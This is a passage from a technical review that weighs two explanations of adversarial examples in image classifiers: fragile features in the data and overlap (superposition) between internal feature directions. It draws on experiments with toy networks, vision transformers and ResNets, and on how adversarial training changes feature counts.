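Engstrom and colleagues replied that they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, and that fixing bugs would therefore not be enough. The original paper has a footnote to the same effect. Nakkiran's experiment refutes the paper's title taken literally, but not this weaker claim. Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that the attacks that failed to transfer were the ones from which models learned nothing, which fits their explanation of transfer. The complaint about the definition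 is harder to answer. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments support a narrower idea of non-robust features than their formula expresses.

### Are the patterns separate from the visible ones?

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, although the term suggests features unrelated to what people see. To check this, they trained networks on relabelled images, where only non-robust features should help. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network's activations, where only robust features should help. The networks should have done no better than chance if the two kinds of feature were unrelated.

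With random labels, the networks scored 21–23% on most of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 sets, where chance is 10%. To rule out leakage, Springer and colleagues repeated the test with consistently swapped labels, which should push accuracy below chance if only visible features matter. Those networks scored 11–14%, only slightly above chance. On nine-class ImageNet, where chance is 11%, they scored 22–24%, which is more convincing.

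The test assumes that the rebuilt images contain only robust features, but Crawford and colleagues have since found that they do not. In networks trained on such images, attackers could manipulate shared patterns with perturbations about as small as those that worked on ordinary networks. Above-chance scores might therefore come from non-robust features that survived the rebuilding. Crawford and colleagues attribute their survival, much as Springer and colleagues would, to robust features being partly made up of non-robust ones. This entanglement is between patterns in the image, so it does not establish that the corresponding directions overlap in the network.

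Non-robust features may also be useful only for the task that produced them. To test this, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary classification, and the other three used no labels: matching two altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images.

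In earlier results on ordinary classification, the dataset of robust features scored 0.85 and the dataset of non-robust features scored 0.82. In the worst of the four settings, the robust features scored 0.79 and the non-robust features 0.31. Attacks transferred well between different network designs trained to classify, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when those networks had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

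Their standard is stricter than that of Ilyas and colleagues, who call a feature useful if it predicts the label. A pattern can predict the label and still be of little use to a network trained without labels, so the low score does not invalidate the 43.7%. The transfer results matter more here. If an attack's success depended only on patterns in the photographs, how a network learned from them should affect it less.

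### Shared weaknesses and private ones

Nakkiran showed that attacks on one network's quirks exist, but had to search for them. Crawford and colleagues measured how often standard attacks exploit such quirks. For each attacked CIFAR-10 network, they trained four more with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and averaged their outputs. They scored each adversarial example by how much it changed this average, relative to the change from replacing the image with one from the other class. They infer that an example scoring near 1 altered a pattern in the data, and that one scoring near 0 exploited a quirk of the attacked network.

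When the attack could shift each pixel by at most 1 level out of 255, 64% of successful examples scored below 0.1. The share fell to 40% at 3 levels, 15% at 5 levels, and 0.2% at 8 levels. Quirks of individual networks are easier to reach, but attacks allowed to make larger changes overwhelmingly exploit weaknesses that the networks share. This suggests that Nakkiran's examples are exceptions at the standard CIFAR-10 limit of 8 levels.

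The two kinds also behave differently. After random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes, ordinary strong attacks still produced the attacker's chosen class 95% of the time, while examples built by Nakkiran's method reverted to the correct class 86% of the time. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly, greatly reduced the share of quirks among weak attacks but did not raise the average size of the perturbation needed to alter shared patterns. Adversarial training roughly quadrupled that size.

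Crawford and colleagues treat whatever the networks share as a feature of the data. This is questionable because networks trained on the same data might also share an arrangement of directions, and an attack on that arrangement would also score highly on their measure. The measure can distinguish shared weaknesses from those specific to one network, but not whether a shared weakness lies in the photographs or in how all the networks store them.

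### The overlap account of the relabelled images

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, notes that the data account explains how networks classify but not how they represent the patterns internally. The overlap account concerns that internal representation, and its supporters need to explain why networks trained on relabelled images are accurate. Gorton and Lewis propose that the perturbations encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", meaning combinations of features that each serve some purpose in the network. This is a theoretical interpretation that they did not test.

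The explanation works only if both networks have similar overlaps, as the pentagon shows. A perturbation that adds features 1 and 3 makes the first network register feature 2, and the experimenter labels the image "2". If the new network has the same pentagon, its later layers also register features 1 and 3 as feature 2. It learns to answer "2" whenever feature 2 registers, so it also gets real examples of feature 2 right. But if the new network keeps the three features apart, it learns only that features 1 and 3 together mean "2", which doesn't help it classify real examples of feature 2.

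Stevinson and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Features that occur together in the data constrain how a network arranges its directions, so networks trained on similar data develop similar interference. In their synthetic networks, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements became more alike. However, a network trained only on relabelled images might arrange its directions differently because its labels are different.

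In the 2019 article *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh described "contaminated" features, which mix a robust, useful feature with a useless one that is easy to change. A readout with interference looks much like this. Engstrom and colleagues objected that an attack on such a feature would change only the useless part, so a new network trained on shifted labels would tie the robust part to the wrong class and fail on real photographs, which did not happen. Their objection holds if the new network can tell the two parts apart, but not if its own directions mix them in the same way, because it then receives only their sum. The relabelling experiment is therefore evidence against overlap only if the second network does not share the first one's overlaps, and nobody in this exchange measured them.

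### What would tell the two accounts apart

Both accounts predict that adversarial examples exist, that many of them transfer, and that making a network robust will reduce its accuracy. They differ on what should happen if the network gets more dimensions while the data stay the same. If overlap between features is the cause, the extra dimensions should reduce it and make attacks harder. If fragile patterns in the data are the cause, the extra dimensions should not help much, because the network would still benefit from using those patterns to predict the label.

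Simple cases show that either cause can make a network vulnerable on its own. The invented cat-and-dog classifier has one feature and one direction, so it has no overlap, yet tiny pixel changes reverse its answer. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, each feature varies independently, so none is a fragile clue to another, yet vulnerability rose as overlap formed. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and say their account complements the data account. Nakkiran's black and white images show that memorising wrong labels can also make a network vulnerable.

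The accounts also differ on what a successful perturbation contains. According to the data account, an attack towards "frog" adds faint patterns that real frogs have, whereas the overlap account says it can add features unrelated to frogs if their directions overlap with the frog direction. Given the directions, the overlap account also predicts how strongly the attack should raise or lower each feature. The data account does not, because a pattern's usefulness and fragility do not determine where a network stores it.

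### How both could be true

The two causes can work in sequence. An attacker can change an image classifier's features only by changing the pixels, and non-robust features are the ones that small pixel changes can alter a lot. If these features overlap with others in the network, the attacker can use them to change the others too.

In the cat-and-dog example, darkening each pixel by 0.04 moved the rescaled feature by about 1.8. If a network stores that feature with an overlap of 0.2 with an unrelated feature, the same attack moves the unrelated feature's readout by 0.36. Ten such patterns in separate parts of a larger image could move that readout by 3.6, although none of them is evidence for the unrelated feature. The patterns are easy to change because of the data, and changing them affects the unrelated feature because the network stores the features with overlap.

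Non-robust features may also create some of the overlap, because a network must fit every faint pattern it learns into the same number of dimensions. Elimadi's toy experiments, in which adversarial training discarded exactly the weak features, are consistent with this idea. If it also holds for image classifiers, a single perturbation could both exploit the first network's overlaps and teach a new network something true about frogs, so finding one property in an attack would not rule out the other.

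## Do successful attacks follow the overlap?

Testing whether attacks change features as the overlaps predict requires knowing the feature directions. Stevinson and colleagues (ICML 2026) studied the last layer of a classifier, the only place where the weights reveal those directions.

### Reading the directions from the weights

The last layer of a classifier, called the classification head, turns the activation vector h into one score per class. The score of class c is the dot product w_c · h, where w_c is row c of the head's weight matrix, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Each score is therefore a readout of the feature "evidence for class c" along the direction w_c. The weights give this direction exactly, so there is no need to estimate it with a sparse autoencoder. The overlap between "cat" and "dog" is the dot product of their rows.

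An ordinary head usually has hundreds of dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. To force the classes to share dimensions, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer in front of the head. This layer is a linear encoder E that compresses its input to m dimensions, and the head then classifies the result into k classes. If m is smaller than k, some of the head's rows have to overlap, so changing m controls the amount of superposition.

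The first experiments used small networks. Each input was a list of numbers divided into k groups, one per class, and the correct class was the one whose group had the largest sum. An attack therefore succeeded only if it changed the network's answer while the same group still had the largest sum. The trained networks represented all the numbers in a group along nearly the same direction in the narrow layer, and that direction nearly matched the head's row for that class.

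### The best attack on a decision between two classes

The earlier calculation of an attacker's best move concerned a single readout. A classifier's answer depends on which of several scores is highest, so an attacker who wants to turn source class s into target class t needs to raise the difference between two of them:

z_t − z_s = (w_t − w_s) · h.

Changing the input by δ changes h by Eδ, so the difference changes by

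(w_t − w_s) · (Eδ) = ( Eᵀ(w_t − w_s) ) · δ.

As before, the best perturbation of length r is proportional to the vector in brackets:

δ* = r · Eᵀ(w_t − w_s) / ‖Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)‖.

If input i has direction vᵢ in the narrow layer, the best attack changes that input in proportion to vᵢ · w_t − vᵢ · w_s, which is how much more it overlaps with the target than with the source. The attack also changes inputs that belong to other classes, unless they overlap equally with the target and the source.

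The pentagon's five directions can also stand for five classes, each with one input. In this example, only class 1 is present, at full strength, and the attacker wants the answer "class 2".

| Class | Overlap with class 2 minus overlap with class 1 | Input before | Input after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.12 | 0 | −0.22 |

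Classes 1 and 2 now tie with scores of 0.65, and any further push in the same direction makes the network answer "class 2". Class 1 still has by far the largest input. The attacker changed the inputs for classes 3 and 5 the most, although neither is the source or the target, and did not change the input for class 4 because it overlaps equally with the source and the target. The perturbation has a length of 0.37. An attacker who cannot push inputs below zero must also leave the input for class 5 unchanged, and needs a perturbation of length 0.47.

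With five dimensions and no overlap, the best attack would change only the inputs for classes 1 and 2. An attack of length 0.71 would bring both to 0.5. Any further push would change the correct answer along with the network's, so the result would be a real example of class 2, not an adversarial example.

Shi and colleagues caution that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability, because it holds for any linear classifier, with or without overlap. Overlap matters because it lets an attacker use the budget on classes that don't affect the correct answer. The formula also covers only two classes at a time. If a third class lies between the source and the target, a successful attack also has to get past that class, and the best route may be different.

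### Tests in small networks

Stevinson and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on their small networks and compared the successful perturbations with the predicted ones. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in ten, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. An independent replication in 2026 got 1.00 in all three cases by letting the attack continue after the network's answer first changed. Random perturbations that succeeded had similarities of only 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21.

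These networks are linear up to their scores, which helps explain the match. The gradient of the difference between two scores is exactly the vector in the formula, and gradient descent follows the gradient. Attacks without access to the gradient are a harder test. One that estimates the gradient by trying small changes reached 0.86 with 30 classes and 0.79 with 90. Square Attack, a random search guided by the scores, reached 0.55 with 90 classes.

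The experiments that change the overlap are more informative. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the networks learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of the 1,000 attacks at each budget tested produced an adversarial example. In another experiment, the layer kept two dimensions while the number of classes grew. With independent classes and a perturbation length of 0.1, accuracy under attack was 100% for two classes, 88.1% for four, 75.4% for six and 56.3% for eight. Accuracy on unaltered inputs stayed at or above 99.6%, so worse general performance does not explain the drop.

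The replication found the same decline, from 100% to 18.7%, with its own attack settings. It also tested five classes in five dimensions, where accuracy under attack was 97.3%. Having as many dimensions as classes removed all or nearly all of the weakness in these networks.

Both experiments change more than overlap. Adding classes gives the attacker more wrong answers to aim for, and widening the layer gives the network more capacity. Stevinson and colleagues came closer to isolating overlap by keeping one class's direction at right angles to all the others during training. When they attacked from class 5 to class 3, the attack didn't change the protected class's inputs. The formula predicts this because the protected class overlaps with neither. So an attacker can leave a class's inputs alone because of the direction the network uses to represent that class, however useful those inputs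 would otherwise be.

### Why an attack on one network works on another

Two networks trained from different random starting weights rarely end up with the same coordinates, but one may be a rotated copy of the other. Let Q be a rotation or reflection, so that QᵀQ is the identity, and let the second network have the encoder QE and the head rows Qw_c. Its best attack is proportional to

(QE)ᵀ(Qw_t − Qw_s) = EᵀQᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = Eᵀ(w_t − w_s),

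which is the best attack on the first network. The rotation changes every number in the activations, but the perturbation depends only on the dot products between directions, and they stay the same. Attacks should therefore transfer when separately trained networks arrive at the same dot products.

Correlations in the data can lead different networks to arrange classes in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on data in which classes were active independently, tended to be active in pairs, or formed a ring where neighbours tended to be active together. With six classes in two dimensions, the similarity between the arrangements of different networks was 0.18 for the independent classes, 0.47 for the pairs and 0.92 for the ring. The share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 33% to 98%.

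If the classes are independent, swapping two of their directions doesn't change the loss, so the random starting weights decide which class goes where. If the classes are correlated in a ring, the starting weights have far less influence. Prieto and colleagues found the same in networks that compressed 12 features with ring-like correlations, and the data affected the arrangement most when the networks had few dimensions. With fewer than six, the networks arranged the features in a circle, in an order that matched the correlations. With six to ten, they arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12, each feature had a direction at right angles to the rest.

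The ring data do not fully rule out the rival account, in which networks share fragile patterns from the data. When neighbouring classes occur together, the inputs of one help predict the other, and two networks could both learn this pattern. The transfer experiment changed the correlations and the arrangement at the same time, so it cannot fully separate the effect of shared patterns from that of shared storage.

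Attacks can transfer between networks that arrange their internal representations differently. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider two networks whose representations differ by any invertible linear map, which may stretch the space as well as rotate it. If the second network's head undoes the map, the two networks compute the same function, so every attack on the input of one works equally well on the other.

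That result also limits what can be inferred from the head's rows. Suppose two classes have perpendicular rows, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Doubling the second coordinate in the head gives (1, 2) and (1, −2), which have a cosine of −0.6. If the encoder halves that coordinate, every output and every attack stays the same. The head's overlaps therefore predict an attack only if the encoder stores each class along the direction in which the head reads it. This was approximately true in the small networks, but the formula doesn't guarantee it, so an experimenter has to check.

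Gupta and colleagues also showed that separately trained networks share little of their coordinate systems. They trained ten copies of ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different random starting weights. Perturbations of the input images transferred well between the networks. Perturbations added directly to one layer's activations fooled the network they were made for but mostly failed on the others, with occasional success at the earliest layer tested. Gupta and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which two networks differ by a random rotation in 512 dimensions. In this model, the effect of an activation change on the second network averages about 3.5% of its original size and is as likely to help the attack as to hinder it.

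### Trucks, cars and bystanders

Stevinson and colleagues also put the narrow layer into full-sized classifiers for photographs. Most of their results come from vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, but they also used ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet. In these classifiers, the pixels pass through many nonlinear layers before they reach the narrow one, so the formula no longer gives the best perturbation exactly. But the head's rows still give a prediction about the other classes.

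Suppose an attack makes the network call a truck a car, and the row for "ship" overlaps with the truck row by 0.6 and with the car row by 0.1. Moving the activations from truck towards car should then push them away from ship, in proportion to 0.1 − 0.6, or −0.5. If "frog" overlaps equally with both, its score should hardly move. Repeating this for all eight bystander classes gives a predicted profile of the attack. Stevinson and colleagues correlated this profile with the one they measured from the actual perturbation, leaving out truck and car because their scores are certain to change, and then averaged over many attacks.

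The table gives these correlations for CIFAR-10. For the vision transformer, it gives them at two limits on how much each pixel can change, in brightness levels out of 255.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Vision transformer, 2 levels | Vision transformer, 8 levels | ResNet-50 | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
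| 10 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

In all three designs, the attacks follow the overlaps more closely when the layer is tighter. The trend is the same but flatter on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For the vision transformer at 2 levels, the correlation falls from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

Part of the trend arises because fewer dimensions leave fewer ways to move from truck to car. In two dimensions, a random movement that favours car over truck has an average cosine of 0.64 with the predicted direction, compared with 0.50 in three dimensions and 0.38 in five. These cosines are only a rough baseline for correlations across eight classes, but it is fairer to compare 0.89 with something like 0.64 than with zero. The vision transformer's correlations at two levels are well above the baseline, while MLP-Mixer's correlations of 0.49 in three dimensions and 0.33 in five are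 slightly below it.

The vision transformer's low accuracy may have affected its results. It classified 89.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly with ten dimensions but only 57.6% with two, and a network that inaccurate might well have unusual weaknesses. Low accuracy doesn't explain the ResNet-50 results, though. Its accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 94.5%, while the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.80. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed at about 83% for every width, and the correlation still rose from 0.15 to 0.38.

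Stevinson and colleagues also added the narrow layer to a vision transformer they had already trained, keeping its other weights frozen. This is a cleaner comparison because the attacked network and the original process the pixels identically up to that layer. Perturbations made for the narrowed network changed the original's scores in a similar pattern, but did not change its answer because it lacked the compression. The narrowed networks became more vulnerable relative to their ordinary accuracy as the layer shrank, and attacks transferred better between them. Different runs arranged the classes in much the same way, with cat next to dog.

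That shared arrangement seems to come from the classes a network confuses. When the researchers started from a vision transformer pretrained on about 14 million images, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its classes were about equally spaced, in an order that varied randomly from run to run. If the arrangement does come from confusion, a shared arrangement of classes in the last layer cannot explain why attacks transfer between very accurate classifiers, though earlier layers could still share one.

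### Overlap without a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues report that overlap also appears in networks without a narrow layer if training uses weight decay, a common setting that penalises large weights. The problem may therefore extend to ordinary classifiers, few of which have a two-dimensional layer before the head.

Prieto and colleagues give a reason why correlated features should share directions. To store d features separately, with a direction of length 1 for each, a network needs weights whose squares add up to about d. If the features are correlated enough to fit well into m dimensions, the network can rebuild them from shared directions with a total of only m. For ten features that fit into four dimensions, the totals are 10 and 4. Weight decay favours the smaller total, even when the network has room to store all ten features separately. In their networks trained on words from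 Wikipedia, related words formed clusters when the layer had 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay.

Overlap can therefore arise even in layers wide enough to avoid it. It may be too small there to matter to an attacker, and the results for the widest layers offer little support for the overlap account.

### The widest layers are no safer

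With ten dimensions for ten classes, the rows of the head are nearly as far apart as they can be. The average size of their overlaps was 0.12 in both ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer, compared with about 0.6 in two dimensions. Ten directions spread as far apart as possible overlap by −1/9, or about 0.11 in size. With overlaps this small, the formula predicts almost no change to the bystander classes, so a low correlation here is not evidence against it.

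But the networks are still easy to attack. The table gives the vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that change each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels. The last column gives its accuracy under 15 kinds of ordinary image damage, such as blur, noise and bad weather.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Unaltered images | Under attack | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
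| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that adversarial vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, since accuracy under attack does not rise and fall with ordinary accuracy the way accuracy on damaged images does. That is a fair point, but the lack of change in accuracy under attack also fits poorly with their own account. Removing most of the overlap in the last layer raised it by only 2.3 percentage points. As a share of ordinary accuracy, it fell from 20% to 15%, the opposite of what they found when they added the narrow layer to a frozen network.

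All four networks fail on most images, so the attack may be strong enough to hide a real difference between them. Smaller perturbations might reveal one. The overlap that matters may also lie in earlier layers, which keep their full width in all four networks and must store many more features than the ten classes. Either way, overlap between classes in the last layer cannot be the main reason the widest network fails.

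Testing the earlier layers would require knowing their features. Stevinson and colleagues began to look for these in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, using sparse autoencoders with 49,152 latents. They replaced the activations of one layer at a time with the autoencoder's reconstruction. On 10,000 images that had fooled the network, this restored the correct answer in only 1% to 2% of cases at layers 2, 5 and 8, and in 11% at layer 11. The latents therefore retain most of what makes the attacks work, as they must if they are to be used to study attacks. But the researchers did not test whether the latents that changed were the ones expected from their overlaps, and they present this part as exploratory.

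### Vulnerable without any overlap

Stevinson and colleagues don't call superposition necessary for vulnerability, because they successfully attacked networks without it. They trained networks on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. Such networks turn each number into waves of a few frequencies and combine the waves to get the sum. The networks represented these waves in directions at right angles to each other, so there was no superposition. Projected gradient descent still broke the networks, with perturbations made up mainly of the frequencies that each network used. None of these attacks transferred to networks that had learned different frequencies.

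*Attacking the Representation Manifold* (2026), a separate study of the same task, also found that successful perturbations concentrate on a network's own frequencies. How well an attack transferred between two networks depended on how many frequencies they shared. In modular addition, then, attacks follow the features a network uses even when those features don't overlap. An attack on a real classifier could likewise closely match the network's internal directions without depending on interference between them.

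## Does training a network to resist attacks remove the overlap?

If overlap makes a network easy to attack, training the network to resist attacks should reduce the overlap. This is easier to test than whether changing the overlap affects robustness. Researchers can already train robust classifiers, but nobody yet knows how to change the overlap throughout a full-sized network without changing anything else.

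Both the overlap account and the data account predict that adversarial training reduces overlap, so a reduction would not show which is correct. The data account holds that this training stops the network from using fragile patterns, which leaves it with fewer features to store in the same dimensions. An increase in overlap would be evidence against the overlap account. Experiments on toy networks have found a reduction, while experiments on image classifiers have had mixed results.

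### Toy networks store fewer features

Gorton and Lewis trained pairs of their toy networks, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Both networks in a pair received equally sparse data, but the sparsity varied between pairs. One network trained normally, and the other minimised the average of its losses on ordinary and attacked inputs. The researchers used the same one-step gradient attack as in their earlier experiment and ran training for 150,000 steps.

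They measured superposition by the number of features per dimension,

‖W‖² / m,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix of feature directions and m is the number of dimensions. A stored feature has a direction of length about 1, so it adds about 1 to the sum, and a dropped feature adds nothing. A network that stored all 100 features would score about 5.

At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis also compared one robust network with one ordinary network and found that the average overlap was about twice as high in the ordinary one. Attacks on the ordinary network activated many overlapping features at once, while those on the robust network activated about as few features as unaltered inputs did.

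These pairs avoid a weakness of the earlier toy experiments, where the networks with more overlap also received sparser inputs. But neither number measures overlap alone. If a network shortened every feature direction by 10%, its score would fall by 19%, even though it had dropped no features and the angles between them were unchanged.

The average overlap is also hard to interpret because a dropped feature overlaps with nothing, which lowers the average. Suppose a network stores 100 features as directions spread evenly through 20 dimensions, with a mean squared overlap of 0.040. If it keeps only 50 of them, again evenly spread, the mean over all the original pairs falls to 0.008, but the mean over the remaining pairs falls only to 0.031. Most of the drop comes from the missing features, and the remaining ones are only slightly better separated. Something like this may have happened here,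 since Gorton and Lewis found that robust networks arranged their features in very similar patterns to ordinary ones.

The number of features per dimension does not fully determine how vulnerable a network is. The robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their scores. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others, based on this result and the unexpected dip in vulnerability at opposite pairs.

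The ReLU may explain the dip, though they did not test this. In an opposite pair, one readout is always the negative of the other, so the ReLU sets one of them to zero and a small attack usually disturbs only one of the two outputs. In the pentagon, pushing the activations towards feature 2 also raises the readouts of both its neighbours.

The networks may be less robust than they appeared, because Gorton and Lewis tested them with the same one-step attack they had used in training. A network can learn to resist that attack while remaining vulnerable to stronger ones.

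### Which features does the network drop?

Elimadi repeated the experiment at four levels of sparsity, with each feature absent from 78% to 90% of inputs, and counted a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. The adversarially trained networks dropped more features at every level, so shorter directions cannot fully explain the lower scores. But when each feature was absent from at least 98% of inputs, both kinds of network stored all 100 features. Many features of real photographs and text may be that rare.

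Elimadi ran a second experiment to find out which features adversarial training removes. It labeled 30 features robust and 70 non-robust, terms borrowed from the data account, and multiplied the robust ones by 6.0 and the non-robust ones by 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels, while the ordinary networks dropped none at the two sparsest levels.

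Much of this result follows from the chosen amplitudes. The loss is a squared error, so missing a robust feature adds (6.0/0.2)², or 900, times as much to the loss as missing a non-robust one. Under any pressure to store fewer features, the network would drop the 70 non-robust ones first.

The size of the attack budget makes the same outcome more likely. The budget is a tenth of the input's average length, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. At the sparsest level this comes to about 0.9, whereas a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attacker could use the budget to switch on about 20 absent weak features at full strength. A network could hardly keep accurate values for the weak features under such an attack, however well it separated their directions.

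The amplitudes do not explain why the ordinary networks kept the weak features, so adversarial training does seem to have caused the other networks to drop them. But the contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the very lenient cut-off of 0.01 can count a feature as stored even when the network barely reproduces it. These networks use the same weights to store a feature and to read it, so a direction of length 0.01 returns only a ten-thousandth of the feature's strength.

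Elimadi acknowledges that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio of the amplitudes, and that the toy features only approximate the original idea of non-robust features, which is about predicting labels. A stronger test would vary a feature's importance and its fragility separately, because in this experiment every important feature was also hard to attack.

The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, and that having fewer features reduces superposition. But overlap amplifies attacks, so training may instead push the network to reduce overlap by dropping the features whose loss hurts performance least. Both explanations predict that the same 70 features disappear.

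Elimadi also found that a kept feature's overlaps with all the others added up to about −1, and took this as a sign that the network had arranged features in opposite pairs. But any set of directions of length 1 that sum to zero gives the same total. In the pentagon, for example, no two features are opposite, yet each one's overlaps with the other four are 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, which add up to −1.

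### Robust image classifiers are easier to reconstruct

Researchers cannot count the features of a real image classifier from its weights, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of superposition. They applied them to four versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One version had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training against perturbations of total length up to 1, 3 and 5 respectively.

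SAEs were trained on the outputs of each network's four main stages, with 8, 16 or 32 latents allowed to be active at a time. For the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed these outputs more accurately for the more robust networks.

Gorton and Lewis expect more superposition to raise the SAE's reconstruction error for several reasons. The SAE's dictionary has more features to cover, and more of them are active on each image. When feature directions are crowded together, the SAE may also represent one strong feature as several others, or miss weak features. Because the robust networks had lower error, Gorton and Lewis conclude that these networks probably have less superposition. They rescaled each network's activations by their mean and standard deviation to keep simple differences between the networks from affecting the comparison, and wrote that they had no other hypotheses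 for the lower error.

The paper also used SAEs to compare ordinary and attacked images. If attacks work through interference, they should activate extra features. The table shows the average number of active latents per image, over 100,000 images of each kind.

| Part of the network | Unaltered images | One-step attack | Repeated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
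| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

A plotting error in the original graph of these results exaggerated the gap between ordinary and attacked images. Gorton and Lewis corrected the error on 15 September 2025. In the corrected graph, the repeated attack still activates 2.8 times as many latents in the last stage.

This is consistent with the overlap account, but also with several other explanations. Under the data account, an attack adds faint patterns that belong to another class, and those would activate extra latents too. An SAE trained on ordinary images may also need more latents to describe any unfamiliar activation vector, whatever the cause.

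### Counting features by their share of activity

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure and found that adversarial training can increase the number of features. They train an SAE on a layer, add up how strongly each latent is active over many inputs, and divide by the total for all latents. Each latent i then has a share pᵢ of the activity. The effective number of features is

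F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

H is the entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, N, and they treat a layer as in superposition if this ratio is above 1.

The method was tested on 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons. The SAE estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated from the networks' weights. In another test, when the penalty on active latents was strong enough, F stopped growing as the dictionary got larger. With a weak penalty, F kept growing because the SAE split features into ever smaller pieces. All these networks had ordinary training, so the tests do not show that F tracks superposition equally well after adversarial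 training.

Bereska and colleagues then trained classifiers of several designs and widths on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, against attacks of increasing strength. On tasks with two classes, adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value. On tasks with ten classes, it cut F by up to 60%, particularly in the early layers. With three classes, it raised F when the attacks were weak and lowered it when they were stronger. Results on the clothing pictures, which are harder to classify than the digits, shifted towards lower F.

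Width had the opposite effect. Networks with a single hidden layer of eight neurons lost effective features on every digit task, while networks with 512 neurons gained them even with ten classes.

Bereska and colleagues explain the pattern by how much a task demands relative to the network's capacity. Networks with little spare capacity (the "scarcity regime") become robust by dropping features, while those with more (the "abundance regime") add features that help them resist attacks. For example, a classifier that can recognise a dog by ten independent features might still recognise it if an attack disrupted three of them. The researchers did not identify the added features, and some results don't fit the pattern. Two-class networks occasionally had fewer effective features than three-class ones.

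Such an expansion was unlikely to appear in the toy networks of Gorton and Lewis. Their features vary independently and the network has to reconstruct each one, so an extra feature cannot serve as a backup for another. In photographs, by contrast, many features indicate the same class.

If the abundance regime is real, a network may not always have to lose some of its features to become robust. Gorton and Lewis argued that it must if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, because superposition lets a network act like a much larger one.

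### More effective features may not mean more overlap

A rise in the feature count F does not by itself contradict the overlap account. If adversarial training raised F from 100 to 200 in a layer with 512 neurons, the layer could still store all 200 features at right angles. Bereska and colleagues report its effects as changes relative to the ordinary network, so a layer whose F doubled could still have fewer features than neurons. They found expansion in wide networks, which are the most likely to have room for the extra features.

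F can also rise without the network gaining features. In the example with four latents, making the shares equal raises F from 2.6 to 4, even though the network still uses the same four directions, with the same overlaps.

The scale of the activations matters too. Suppose an activation vector consists of a single feature at strength s, and the SAE has a latent z with exactly the right direction. Training the SAE minimises

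(s − z)² + λz,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The best value is z = s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With the penalty of 0.1 that Bereska and colleagues used, a feature at strength 0.04 leaves no trace. If adversarial training doubled all the activations, the same feature would reach 0.08 and start to count. Gorton and Lewis rescaled their activations before training SAEs, but the settings that Bereska and colleagues list include no such step.

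### Two results for ResNet-18

Both groups studied ResNet-18, and their results seem to conflict in the later layers.

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
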